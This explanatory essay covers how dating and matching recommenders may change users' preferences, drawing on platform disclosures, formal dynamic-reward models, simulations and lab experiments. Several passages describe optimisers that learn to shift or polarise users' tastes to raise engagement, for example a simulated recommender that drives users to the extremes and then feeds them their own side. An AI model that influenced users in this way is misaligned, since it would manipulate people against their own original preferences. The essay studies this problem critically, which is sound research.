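# Aligning a Recommender to Preferences It Helps to Form: Evidence from Dating and Matching Platforms

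## How matching platforms suggest partners, and what it means to change a preference

A matching platform, such as a dating app, introduces people to each other. Sites that pair employers with job seekers work in much the same way. Most matching platforms run a recommender system, software that selects which of many thousands of profiles each user sees, and in what order. Dating apps use a reciprocal recommender, in which a match needs a yes from both sides. In ASU News' *How dating app algorithms are changing the way people meet*, Liesel Sharabi, who studies mate selection at Arizona State University, says that online dating is the most common way people meet and that algorithms therefore make more and more of the introductions.

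An operator that wants to give users what they want has to infer it from whom they like, pass over or write to. Users make all of these choices among profiles that the system picked, often beside a label or hint that it supplied, so its suggestions help to produce the evidence for its next suggestions. Suppose a user's likes drift over a year towards a certain kind of person. The operator may have got better at finding what the user wanted all along, the user may have come to want something else, or the user may want the same thing as before but have changed their mind about who would say yes. The record of likes could look the same in all three cases.

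### From profile to match

The Japanese dating service CoupLink, with over 1.5 million cumulative users, is a good example because *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) gives its ranking formula. The paper describes CoupLink's matching process as entirely standard. The platform recommends a receiver (usually a woman) to a proposer (usually a man). The proposer logs in and sends a like. The receiver logs in, sees it and sends a like back. Only then can the two exchange messages.

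The platform controls the first of these steps and has to forecast the rest. It does so from data on its users, typically with binary classification, a family of methods that estimate the probability of a yes-or-no event. For proposer *i* and receiver *j* the forecasts combine into one number:

δ = λᵢ × α × λⱼ × β

Here λᵢ and λⱼ are the chances that each of them logs in, α is the chance that he likes her once he logs in, and β is the chance that she returns the like once she sees it. CoupLink's existing system computes δ for each pair and shows each proposer a fixed number of receivers, those with the highest δ.

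An invented example shows the effect of multiplying these probabilities. A man who logs in on half of all days would like Aya with probability 0.4 and Emi with probability 0.2. Aya logs in half the time and returns 5% of such likes, while Emi logs in 80% of the time and returns 40%. His δ with Aya is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.005, and with Emi it is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.032. Emi ranks far above Aya, although he is twice as likely to like Aya. A reciprocal recommender that ranks this way shows people a compromise between whom they would choose and who would choose them back, and the people who receive the list can't see how the two were weighed.

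The list is also short. Sekiya and colleagues assume that each proposer looks at a fixed number of profiles, his "cognitive capacity", and ignores the rest. With so few places, the ranking matters a great deal, and it tends to fill them with the same receivers, those whom many proposers would like, who log in often and who readily return likes. Those receivers then collect more matches than they can follow up. To account for this, Sekiya and colleagues count "effective" matches. They suppose that a receiver with several matches in a day pursues just one, picked at random, so a match with someone who expects μ matches counts as only (1 − e^(−μ))/μ of a match. This factor is 0.63 at one expected match and about 0.2 at five. Their remedy limits each receiver's exposure by the number of likes or matches it should bring her, instead of the usual limit on how many proposers see her. On CoupLink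 itself, the change spread likes and matches more evenly.

Users like some of the suggested profiles and pass on others, and the platform adds these responses to its data, refits its models, and repeats the cycle. The new data include no responses to profiles that users weren't shown. These gaps can be deliberate. On Grindr, the largely gay dating and social app, passing on one of the day's suggested profiles keeps it out of the suggestions for at least 60 days, so even after a hasty pass, the user has no chance to respond to that suggestion again during that time.

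### The large apps in late 2026

The big companies disclose much less than this. They have also been under commercial strain. According to Marketplace's *How dating apps hope to win users back* (2026), global revenue from dating apps fell for the first time in 2025, and Bumble is leaving the stock market after a sale to an investment firm. Companies have commonly responded by replacing endless swiping with fewer, better-chosen suggestions and by using a lot of AI.

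Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, listed Hinge's Recommendation System among the app's AI-powered features in its results for the third quarter of 2025 (Match Group, 2025). It said the system was meant to improve "connection quality" and make engagement more meaningful, but did not explain how it works. It gave a little more detail about Tinder's Chemistry, which applies deep learning to data that users agree to share, including insights from the photos on their phones, and picks out a few "highly compatible" profiles each day. In November 2025, Chemistry was available only in New Zealand and Australia, with more countries to follow.

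*Tinder revolutionized dating, then stopped innovating* (Umoh, October 2026) describes a companywide measure that Tinder's staff are trying to increase, called "sparks", which are conversations between matched users that reach at least six back-and-forth exchanges. Tinder had analysed millions of messages and found that these conversations were more likely to turn into flirting and plans to meet. According to the chief executive, Spencer Rascoff, matches had risen 14% in a year and more users were reaching the threshold. But in the second quarter of 2026 Tinder's revenue fell 1%, its paying users 5% (to 8.5 million) and its daily users 4%. A spark is surely a better target than a swipe, but it still counts what people do and doesn't show whether they were glad of it.

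Grindr has gone furthest in selling the recommendations themselves. In November 2026 it launched Edge, a paid AI tier, worldwide at $120 a month (Wetherill, 2026, *Grindr defends $120 subscription*). Its other paid tiers cost between $22.99 and $44.99. Grindr lists three components: Discover, a daily set of personalised recommendations; Profile Insights, which offers clues about whom a user is "likely to vibe with"; and A-List, a recap of past chats and missed connections. Users can switch the AI features off. During the pilot, the company randomised the price across eligible users, according to its product chief (Balance, 2026, *Testing EDGE, our first full-powered gAI™️ subscription*). Randomising the content of the recommendations would be just as feasible and would reveal much more about their influence.

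Separately from Edge, Grindr offers a daily set of six profiles called For You. Users who have not consented to help improve the company's AI features receive profiles that are popular with other users instead of a personal selection. This illustrates that there is no neutral list to fall back on, since popularity is also a ranking.

### A rule for saying yes

To say what any of these features does to a person's preferences takes a model of the choice, and a very simple one will do. A user likes candidate *i* when

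p × u − c > v

where *p* is the chance, as the user believes it to be, that *i* will say yes; *u* is the value the user places on a match with *i*; *c* is the cost of approaching, in effort, money or embarrassment; and *v* is the value of waiting for someone else.

The rule assumes that each like uses up a turn, so it suits apps that limit likes or profiles better than apps that allow unlimited swiping. If the user can keep looking after a failed approach, the condition becomes p × (u − v) > c. For any candidate worth more than waiting, a change in each term still affects the decision in the same direction, so the simpler rule is sufficient.

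The value *u* depends on what the user believes about the candidate's qualities and how much weight the user gives to each one. The weights reflect the user's taste, so two people can agree on every fact about a candidate and still disagree about whether to marry them.

The bluntest way for a platform to alter a user's choices is to change the menu, meaning the set of candidates who appear. Chemistry's few profiles, Grindr's six and CoupLink's ranked list all do this, and they can change which profiles a user likes without changing anything about the user. The digital-rights group EFF notes that Grindr's AI features include recommendations based on a user's inferred "type". These recommendations also change the menu, although they rely on an inference about the user's taste.

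The attainability belief, *p*, is a person's estimate of the chance that someone they approach will say yes. Edge acts on *p* directly, since the signals in Profile Insights include the likelihood of a response, according to Global Dating Insights' *Grindr expands AI integration with new premium features*. A long run of unanswered messages also lowers *p*. If someone stops writing to doctors because doctors never reply, their *p* for doctors has fallen, but they still like doctors.

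Beliefs about compatibility enter through *u*. The dating app Known has an AI voice interview its users for about 15 minutes and later sends them a match, with a written summary of why the two could suit each other. *No more swiping?* (South China Morning Post, 2026) describes a San Francisco user who read her summary, decided that the stranger was not her type, and was not keen to pay $15 to meet. Such a summary can therefore fail to persuade. When it does persuade, it may also affect the outcome. Sharabi's research suggests that people who believe they are highly compatible with a match may approach the interaction more positively, which can affect how things develop. A claim of compatibility could therefore help make the match compatible. It would still have done so by changing a belief, and Sharabi thinks it a myth that the algorithms know the secret of compatibility.

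A person's taste is how they would rank potential partners if the options, the information about them and the chance of success were all held fixed. Changing someone's taste means changing how much weight they give to different traits. None of the companies above advertises a feature for this. If it happens, it is presumably a by-product of spending months seeing one kind of person or being told that this kind is "your type".

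Selectivity, *v* in the rule, is how good an option must look before a person says yes to it. A user who expects plenty of good candidates tomorrow has less reason to accept one today. Patrick Kump, an analyst who spoke to Marketplace, thinks the industry was originally built on giving users "an abundance of swipes", which under the rule would give everyone a reason to hold out. Grindr's For You page displays a countdown to the next set of profiles, which bears fairly directly on *v*. The menu can also affect choices by changing selectivity, as when a middling candidate appears among excellent ones.

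In addition to these five levers, a platform can change the cost *c*, which affects what people do but not what they want. Hinge's AI-written conversation starters lower *c*, while Known's $15 charge raises it.

### One like, six explanations

Nora uses a dating app. She scores potential partners from 0 to 10 on two things, how similar their outlook on life is to hers and how much they love climbing. Outlook has a weight of 4 and climbing a weight of 2. In March the app shows her a keen climber whose outlook seems only moderately close to hers. She gives this person 5 for outlook and 10 for climbing, so *u* is 4 × 5 + 2 × 10 = 40. She puts the chance of a yes at 0.3, the cost of approaching at 4 and the value of waiting at 10. The left side of the rule is 0.3 × 40 − 4 = 8, which is less than 10, so she passes.

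In April the app shows her a keen climber and she likes the profile. Everything is the same as in March except for the differences listed in the table.

| What differs in April | p | u | c | p × u − c | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu: this climber is someone else, with an outlook of 8 | 0.3 | 52 | 4 | 11.6 | 10 |
| Attainability belief: a label marks the climber as likely to reply | 0.4 | 40 | 4 | 12 | 10 |
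| Compatibility belief: a summary persuades Nora that the outlook is 8, not 5 | 0.3 | 52 | 4 | 11.6 | 10 |
| Taste: climbing now carries a weight of 3 | 0.3 | 50 | 4 | 11 | 10 |
| Selectivity: Nora expects less from waiting | 0.3 | 40 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Cost: the app drafts her first message | 0.3 | 40 | 1 | 11 | 10 |

In every row the left side now exceeds *v*, and the app logs that Nora passed on a climber in March and liked one in April. The rows for the menu and for compatibility even use the same arithmetic. They differ in whether the climber really is closer to Nora in outlook or she has merely come to think so. This difference matters a great deal to Nora, but the log doesn't record it.

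Comparing candidates with the other terms held fixed distinguishes a change in taste from the other changes in the table. Suppose Nora is choosing between the March climber and a second candidate who scores 8 for outlook and 5 for climbing. Her facts about both stay the same, and both are certain to say yes to her. With her old weights, she ranks the second candidate first, by 42 to 40. If her weight on climbing rises to 3, the climber wins by 50 to 47. None of the other changes in the table would reverse that ranking. Only the change in taste is therefore a preference shift in the strict sense, and it is called an induced preference shift when something a recommender showed or said caused it.

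The definition is deliberately narrow and does not cover every harm. An app that wrongly convinces a user that nobody attractive will ever reply may do real damage, even though it leaves the user's tastes unchanged. The definition excludes such cases because a false belief about one's chances needs a different remedy from a changed taste, and an experiment that detects one may not detect the other.

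It also shows how little a fitted model can recover by itself. CoupLink's like rate α predicts whether the whole inequality will hold for a given pair, and that single number doesn't separate *u* from *p*, *c* or *v*. Suppose Nora's April like came from the "likely to reply" label. When the operator refits its model, her predicted like rate for climbers rises, so more climbers appear on her list and she has more chances to like them. By autumn, her record could look like that of a woman whose taste had shifted toward climbers. A system that scores higher when users send more likes can also gain by changing any of these terms, including taste, and the formal models start from that incentive.

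How much Nora's row in the table matters depends on what the system should serve, and there are three main standards for deciding that. Under revealed preference, a recommender should give people what their choices suggest they want. Under reflective endorsement, it should serve the preferences a person would approve of after informed thought about them and where they came from. Under autonomy, it should leave people to govern their own choices, by their own reasons and values and with adequate options.

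## Formal models of a recommender that can change its users

Formal models show that, under fairly ordinary conditions, a platform could raise its score by changing its users instead of finding people they would like anyway. Theory cannot establish how often real platforms do this.

### A reward function that can change

Most of the models start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that makes a series of choices and receives a score for each. It has four parts. The states are the possible situations; for a dating app, a state is the user's record so far. The actions are the profiles the app could show next. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state after each action, which includes the chance that the user likes the profile. A reward function assigns a number to each step, such as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. "Markov"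 refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the record has to contain everything from the past that affects what happens next.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the horizon is the number of steps over which the rewards add up. Reinforcement learning methods search by trial and error for a policy with a high total reward.

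An ordinary Markov decision process has a single reward function. If a match with a climber is worth 40 to Nora in March, it is still worth 40 in December, whatever the app has shown her in between. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds a parameter, θ, for the person's state of mind, with a separate reward function R_θ for each value of θ. The transition function gives the probabilities of the next state and the next θ, based on the current state, the current θ and the system's action. An action can therefore change both what happens to a person and how that person rates it.

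Carroll and colleagues define θ to include anything that affects how someone evaluates an outcome, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An app that persuades Nora that a stranger shares her outlook changes her beliefs, and therefore her θ, without changing her taste. Showing that a system gains by changing θ therefore does not prove that it gains from an induced preference shift.

Once θ can change, somebody has to decide whose judgement counts at each step. A natural answer is the person as they are at that step, which gives the objective

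R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + R_θ₂(step 2) + …

The 2024 paper calls this real-time reward. It argues that recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks already optimise for it in effect, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

In one example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially rates the first exposure at −100, but once he has changed, he rates each further exposure at +100. At any horizon longer than two steps, the policy with the highest real-time reward is to convert Bob and keep showing him conspiracy theories, although he would have objected at the start.

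An influence incentive is a feature of a training objective that lets a system score higher by changing its users. Carroll and colleagues' formal definition is stricter. An objective creates such an incentive if every policy that maximises it makes the user's preferences, θ, develop differently than if the system had done nothing. For a dating app, it is hard to say what doing nothing would mean, because showing no profiles is a poor baseline and no list of profiles is neutral.

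### Ten suggestions

The same incentive can arise on a dating app even when none of the content is objectionable and nobody intends harm. Omar, a hypothetical user, approaches everyone his app suggests. Candidates of kind A say yes to him with probability 0.1, and candidates of kind B with probability 0.5. At first he values a match with an A at 10 and a match with a B at 1. Once the app has suggested three Bs, his values change permanently to 2 for an A and 6 for a B.

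The expected satisfaction from a suggestion is the chance of a yes times the value of the match. At the start, this is 0.1 × 10 = 1 for an A and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for a B. After the change, it is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for an A and 0.5 × 6 = 3 for a B.

| Number of suggestions | Total if always A | Total if always B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.5 + 21 = 22.5 |

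A system that looks only one suggestion ahead shows Omar an A. Changing his preferences first becomes worthwhile when the system looks four suggestions ahead, and over ten suggestions, always showing B yields more than twice the total reward of always showing A. No mix of A and B does better, because showing an A before his preferences change only delays the change.

This objective doesn't mention Omar's tastes, and nobody at the company need have thought about them. The incentive to change them comes from the Bs' willingness to say yes. If Bs accepted him as rarely as As do, a B would be worth only 0.6 after the change, and the system would gain nothing by changing his tastes. So when a match needs a yes from both sides, the system gains by instilling tastes for people who are likely to say yes. Over ten suggestions, always showing B gives a better result even if Omar's value for a B rises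 only from 1 to 2.5. The fall in his value for an A, from 10 to 2, does not lower the system's total, because it no longer shows him any As.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases where θ has two possible values, transitions are deterministic and θ cannot change back once it has changed. If the long-run average reward achievable after the change exceeds the best average without it, real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough. For Omar, the average is 3 after the change and 1 without it.

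Whether the Bs leave Omar worse off depends on which tastes are used to value them. By the tastes he started with, ten Bs are worth 5 and ten As are worth 10. By the tastes he ends up with, ten Bs are worth 30 and ten As are worth 2. The mathematics does not determine which θ should be used.

The example assumes that Omar's tastes change all at once and never revert, that the Bs keep saying yes half the time however many men the app sends them, and that the system can measure satisfaction directly, whereas a real one would have to count likes or matches. Its most important assumption is that being shown Bs makes Omar want them more, which would need to be tested in experiments on people. If his tastes did not change, ten Bs would score 5, compared with 10 for the As, and showing him As would be better at every horizon.

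Even if Omar's ratings did change in this way, his taste might not have. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models people who have to infer their own preferences from what they consume. Omar may always have been a man who would get on with Bs but had never met any. In that case, the app would have helped him by teaching him about his taste without changing it.

The model also shows how an app could hinder this learning. People learn the most about what they like by trying one good at a time. When qualities always appear together, people learn little and can go on holding a mistaken belief. If every B whom Omar sees is also tall and lives nearby, he is unlikely to find out which of these qualities he likes.

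### Simulated users

Researchers can use simulated users to test whether a standard training algorithm would find an incentive like this. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) built such a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Every preference and every item of content is a direction on a circle. Content that points the same way as a user's preference gives the most engagement, content at a right angle gives none, and content that points the opposite way gives negative engagement. At each step the recommender shows a mix of content and the user picks an item. The user is more likely to pick an item that has a larger share of the mix or offers more engagement.

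The user's preference then changes, following a rule the researchers adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. A simulated user expects future feeds to resemble the most common items in the current one, and drifts towards preferences that would make such feeds more enjoyable. This effect is mild because engagement as judged by the current preference gets nine-tenths of the weight.

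All the users started near 130° on the circle. Users near 80° chose less randomly than the rest, and users near 270° even less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from both groups. These regions play the same role as the Bs' readiness to say yes in Omar's case.

The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the current step only, and another to maximise it over a long horizon. The long-horizon system collected 7.49 units of engagement, compared with 5.71 for the one-step system. It did so by driving users away from their starting point and bunching them in one part of the circle. Most users drifted the other way when a recommender picked content at random. The researchers then rescored the same choices by the preferences users had held at the outset. The one-step system's score fell to 1.99 and the long-horizon system's to −0.08, so the choices users made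 under the long-horizon system had about zero value by their original preferences.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the experiment so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users, and that this would not happen in every real setting. They showed that a general-purpose algorithm will find a way to raise its score by changing users when one exists, without being told about it.

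In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a recommender that learned to get more clicks by polarizing left-wing and right-wing users. It made 30 suggestions to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Following some studies of social media, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that an article from the opposing side strengthens users' preference for their own side. One user initially clicked left-wing articles 40% of the time and all others 10% of the time. The trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which way the user leaned, and the second quarter showing mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked. It then switched to left-wing articles, which the user, now further to the left, clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and left the centrist's opinions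 alone because it had no means of shifting them.

A simpler strategy, which suggested sources at random for ten rounds and then kept suggesting the most successful one, earned about as much as the manipulative strategy. Manipulation therefore can't have gained much, yet repeated training still converged on it. This is worrying because a small advantage is enough to steer an optimiser. The nearest equivalent on a dating app would be showing a user a series of hopeless candidates before a decent one, although that would presumably make the user less selective without changing their taste.

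Ionescu, Hannák and Joseph (2021), in *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms*, simulated a dating platform. The simulation starts with 300 users of two races, adds four more each day and runs for 2,000 days. Each user gives weights to a partner's traits, including race. A good interaction with someone of the same race raises the weight on race, and a bad one lowers it. The weights also drift towards social norms. When the researchers removed the option to filter by race, the share of long-term relationships that were interracial rose from 10.5% to 18.3%.

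Some of that rise would have happened even if tastes were fixed, because users who can't filter by race meet more people of the other race. The main experiment kept the effect of each interaction on preferences at 2% in every run, so we can't tell from the headline figure how much of the rise came from the options users were shown and how much from changed preferences. Ionescu and colleagues stress that the benefits depend on assumptions about the surrounding society.

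### Drift without a plan

An obvious response is to train systems that look only one step ahead. CoupLink's formula already works roughly like this, because it predicts a single exchange of likes and gives no weight to what the user will want next month. A one-step objective does not reward a system for changing users' tastes for later gain. It also rules out any influence that takes several steps.

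Optimizing one step at a time doesn't remove every incentive, though. In another example from the 2024 paper, clickbait brings more immediate reward than good content but makes users distrust later recommendations. The one-step system always chooses clickbait because it ignores the later loss. A system with a longer horizon takes that loss into account, and Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

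A system can also change people without having an incentive to. Suppose Omar's one-step app runs out of As for three days and shows him Bs, which changes his values as before. When the As return, the app compares 0.2 for an A with 3 for a B and keeps showing Bs permanently. Each choice was the best available at the time, but Omar ends up in the same state as he would have with the version that had an incentive to change him.

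On a reciprocal recommender, this could happen without a shortage, because a formula like CoupLink's already ranks the responsive Emi above the more appealing Aya. If exposure does change taste, a one-step ranking of this kind steadily shifts people's tastes towards those who are active and willing.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, give the simplest mathematics of such a drift. They represent a user's taste as an arrow *w* of length one and an item as another such arrow, *q*. The user's liking for the item is *w·q*, which equals 1 when the arrows coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Each time the user consumes the item, taste changes to

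w + η (w·q) q

and the model then rescales the result to length one. The number η sets the speed. A liked item pulls taste towards itself, and a disliked one pushes taste away.

If the recommender keeps repeating one item, each repetition divides the tangent of the angle between the arrows by 1 + η. With η at 0.1, a user who starts at an angle of 80° barely likes the item, with a liking of 0.17. This rises to 0.42 after ten repetitions, 0.76 after twenty and 0.95 after thirty. A user who starts at 100° mildly dislikes the item and comes to dislike it as strongly as the first user likes it. As Dean and Morgenstern point out, maximising reward is therefore almost trivial in this model. The recommender can pick any item the user likes a little and show it repeatedly. The operator would see predicted and actual liking rise together and could easily conclude that the system had learned what the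 user already liked.

Chance can decide which way the drift goes. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, model one user whose opinion lies between −1 and 1 and a recommender that mostly repeats whichever side has drawn more clicks. Users with the same starting opinion split into two groups, according to which side gets ahead. The average gap between the groups in the long run is

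2 × γ/(α + γ) × (1 − 2ε)

where γ is the weight of recommendations in the user's opinion, α is the weight of the user's original view, and ε is the share of recommendations that go to the other side. With equal weights and ε at 0.1, the gap is 0.8 on a scale of length 2. The starting opinion doesn't appear in the formula at all. When a platform finds that two of its users want different things, it may be looking at a difference that its own early suggestions created.

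One-step training is also harder to achieve than it sounds. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that change their own input data by altering users' interests or which users stay. They call an incentive hidden if a system does not act on it, and they devised small tests of whether incentives stay hidden.

In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Defecting always adds half a point now and takes away a full point at the next step. An agent that counts only the present reward should defect, and ordinary training produced agents that did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Agents in large populations often cooperated, giving up present reward for future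 reward. No agent's own objective included future reward, so the incentive came from selection among the learners. In a toy news recommender where exposure changes users' interests, the same selection made accuracy rise sooner and interests drift faster and further.

Dating companies may well do something similar without meaning to. Suppose a company runs a dozen versions of a one-step ranking model for three months and keeps the version with the most conversations at the end. Although each model is optimised only one step ahead, the company is selecting on results after three months, so it will favour versions that happened to make users easier to please or drove away those who were hard to match.

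A result from July 2026 concerns how much weight engagement can safely carry in such a loop. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, model a network of users with opinions on several topics. Their platform gets a reward of weight E for recommendations that agree with users' opinions. It pays penalties for polarisation (weight P), for moving opinions away from where they would otherwise have settled (D) and for heavy exposure (X). When the weights are the same for all users and topics, and a further penalty for mismatched recommendations is negligible, their condition for a well-behaved optimum reduces to

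P + D > E² / 4X

Because E is squared, a platform that doubles its reward for engagement must make the left-hand side four times as large to keep the guarantee. If X is 1 and P and D add up to 1, the guarantee holds only while E is below 2. Beyond that point, Mariano and Frasca construct cases in which the policy that minimises the platform's total cost leaves opinions unstable, and others in which no best policy exists. A strong enough reward for engagement could therefore outweigh a modest penalty for changing users.

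### What simulated users cannot show

In all these models, the researchers chose the rule by which exposure changes people, and their rules differ. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, showing people what they like makes them like it more. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's, users' preferences harden when they see what they dislike. Dean and Morgenstern also cite evidence that people quickly get bored with very similar recommendations, and boredom would weaken the preferences that their rule strengthens. A dating app that showed Omar only Bs might make him like them less. The researchers derive the consequences of each rule correctly, but their models contain no evidence about which rule describes people choosing partners.

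The items in most of these models are articles or videos, which, unlike people, can't turn anyone down or run out. If an app steered thousands of men towards the Bs, the Bs would get more offers than they could follow up and would accept a smaller share of them. With Omar's new values, a B is worth more than an A originally was only while that share stays above one in six, so crowding could weaken or remove the incentive. The app's suggestions might also be changing the Bs' own tastes at the same time.

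Users can also leave. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) compares a user who keeps consuming at a fixed rate with one who cuts back, and the platform earns less from the one who cuts back. People can defend themselves this way when an app keeps offering them the wrong partners, but only if they notice before their tastes change.

A single θ is also a crude description of a person. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) builds on the dynamic-reward model but divides preferences into layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to someone's identity, and values. A month of suggestions might well change whom a user is attracted to on a given night without changing their wish to raise children in a particular faith. A model with one θ either changes both or ignores the difference between them.

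In a simulation, researchers can look up what their users really prefer. Carroll and colleagues also tried to estimate those preferences using only the kind of data a real platform has, by training a neural network on slates and choices. The network ranked the recommenders in the right order. But when they scored the long-horizon system by the preferences that users would have developed under random recommendations, the network's estimate was 2.05 and the true figure was −1.09. Even these estimates required an assumption about how preferences turn into choices, which would be much harder to defend on a dating app, where a like also depends on the user's hopes of a reply.

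According to the same 2022 paper, the extent of unwanted influence on preferences in practice had not yet been measured. More simulations won't measure it, because researchers must set the rate at which exposure changes taste before running them.

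## Laboratory experiments on suggested partners

An experiment can measure how much exposure to a kind of person changes what someone wants, because researchers can randomly assign suggestions and hold everything else fixed. Most experiments on suggested partners measure only how a suggestion affects a choice or rating made a few minutes later.

### A badge and a familiar face

Agudo and Matute (2021), in *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, tested whether a fictitious algorithm could influence people's choices of politicians and dates. Every participant first took a fake personality test. They all received the same report, which was vague enough to fit almost anybody, yet participants in the first experiment rated its accuracy at 6.7 out of 9 on average. Participants therefore generally saw the algorithm as insightful before it recommended anyone.

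The 280 people in Experiment 3 looked at 40 photographs of possible dates for one second each. They then rated from 1 to 9 how willing they would be to message each of eight people. Four of the eight were targets, and the researchers varied which photographs were used as targets, so the targets were no better looking on average than the other four. One group saw a badge reading "+90% compatibility" on each target. A second group saw no badges, but each target had appeared five times among the earlier photographs. A third group received neither treatment.

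The repeated photographs rely on the mere exposure effect, the tendency to like something more after encountering it several times. Agudo and Matute call this condition covert, meaning only that nobody mentioned the influence. They did not hide the repetitions, and doing so might have spoiled the effect. In *Exposure Is Not Enough*, participants rated repeated faces as more pleasant when they consciously saw them, but not when the researchers kept the faces from their awareness.

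Experiment 4 had 400 participants, who rated either dates or politicians and had two seconds to look at each face. The table gives each effect as *d*, the gap between the targets' average rating and the other candidates', divided by the spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The *p*-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the influence had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05. The last column is calculated from the published test statistics, without correcting for multiple comparisons.

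| Experiment and setting | Influence | d | Published p | Uncorrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, dating | Repeated exposure | 0.24 | 0.003 | below 0.001 |
| 3, dating | Badge | 0.24 | 0.083 | 0.008 |
| 4, dating | Repeated exposure | 0.41 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 4, dating | Badge | 0.21 | 0.097 | 0.005 |
| 4, politics | Repeated exposure | 0.26 | 0.310 | 0.024 |
| 4, politics | Badge | 0.49 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

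These figures don't fully support the popular summary that covert influence works in dating and open advice does not. In Experiment 3 the two effects were the same size. Only one was significant, but that doesn't make the difference between them significant, and the test of whether the three groups responded differently was not significant (*p* = 0.087).

The badge's published *p*-values are also very conservative. They are consistent with a correction for comparing every pair of averages in the experiment (15 pairs in Experiment 3 and 28 in Experiment 4), most of which are of no interest. Such a correction makes sense when researchers search their results for anything unusual, but Agudo and Matute had predicted before Experiment 3 that the badge would work, and a single planned test would have confirmed it. In both experiments, the badge probably made people more willing to write.

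Experiment 4 provides some evidence that the setting matters. The three-way interaction, which tests whether the advantage of one method over the other depends on the setting, was significant at *p* = 0.018. But it combines two differences that are inconclusive on their own. The published statistics imply a *p*-value of about 0.13 for exposure's advantage over the badge in dating, and about 0.06 for the badge's advantage in politics. Both differences also depend on the strength of the treatments, which were five exposures and one plain badge. A more convincing recommendation might have outperformed exposure in dating.

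The exposure effect is also not fully dependable. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which participants saw 24 faces a varying number of times and later rated how much they would like each person. The researchers used procedures that had produced the effect elsewhere, but found substantial evidence against an overall effect of repetition. When the effect does appear, liking for a repeated image tends to rise and then fall. Dean and Morgenstern's rule that every repetition of a liked item strengthens the liking fits only the rise.

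### Belief or taste

The badge presumably works by changing beliefs about compatibility. A participant who trusts it expects to get on better with the target, which raises *u*, the value of a match. The participant may also infer that a compatible person is more likely to reply, which raises *p*, the attainability belief. Agudo and Matute asked only about willingness to send a message, so their data can't separate the two effects.

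Repeated exposure is harder to classify. If it changes how someone ranks two people, their taste seems to have changed, because repetition adds no facts about the candidate and no reason to expect a reply. But participants also looked at each target for five extra seconds and may have noticed more. They may also have valued familiarity all along, in which case the repetitions made four faces more familiar without changing what participants valued.

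For a recommender, it matters more whether the liking spreads to similar people the user hasn't seen. Meeting some Bs made Omar, the invented user whose app kept showing him candidates of kind B, want other Bs. Agudo and Matute measured liking for the four photographs they had repeated, which doesn't show whether it spreads to new faces. A test for an induced preference shift would show participants a series of, say, red-haired people and then ask about red-haired people they had never seen, preferably some weeks later.

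The candidates were also fictitious, and participants knew nothing about them beyond a face. Agudo and Matute reply that the lack of consequences applied equally to every condition and so can't explain the differences between targets and controls. This is a good defence of the claim that an effect exists, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be on a real app. They also expect a real system with personal data to have a much stronger influence. It might, but real users can read profiles and risk wasting an evening, and both could weaken a badge's influence.

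### The same profiles with a different explanation

Open advice influenced choices considerably in an experiment by Tong, Hancock and Slatcher (2016), reported in *Online dating system design and relational decision making*. Students created a dating profile and returned a week later to see four possible partners, supposedly other participants. All 83 students picked the person they found most attractive. The experimenters told 35 of them that an algorithm had found all four compatible and had identified one as the "most optimal" match. In fact, they had run no algorithm and always gave the label to the same preselected profile. Nineteen of the 35 chose that profile, compared with about nine expected by chance.

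The statistics for the 48 students who chose without advice imply that no profile attracted more than 17 of them, or 35%, compared with 54% for the labelled profile. The label, rather than the profile's own popularity, probably accounts for much of the difference, although the groups are too small to show how much.

Both groups saw the same four people, so the menu can't explain the result. The label most likely changed the students' beliefs about compatibility, and perhaps also about attainability, since the algorithm had supposedly used information from both sides. The students thought the candidates were real, so the stakes were somewhat higher than in Agudo and Matute's experiments. However, no candidate could turn the students down, and the experiment ended with a questionnaire.

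The students who received the invented advice also felt more in control of their choice (4.77 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.03 for the others). This is a problem for measuring autonomy by asking users whether they feel in control, because the advice swayed the students' choice while raising that feeling.

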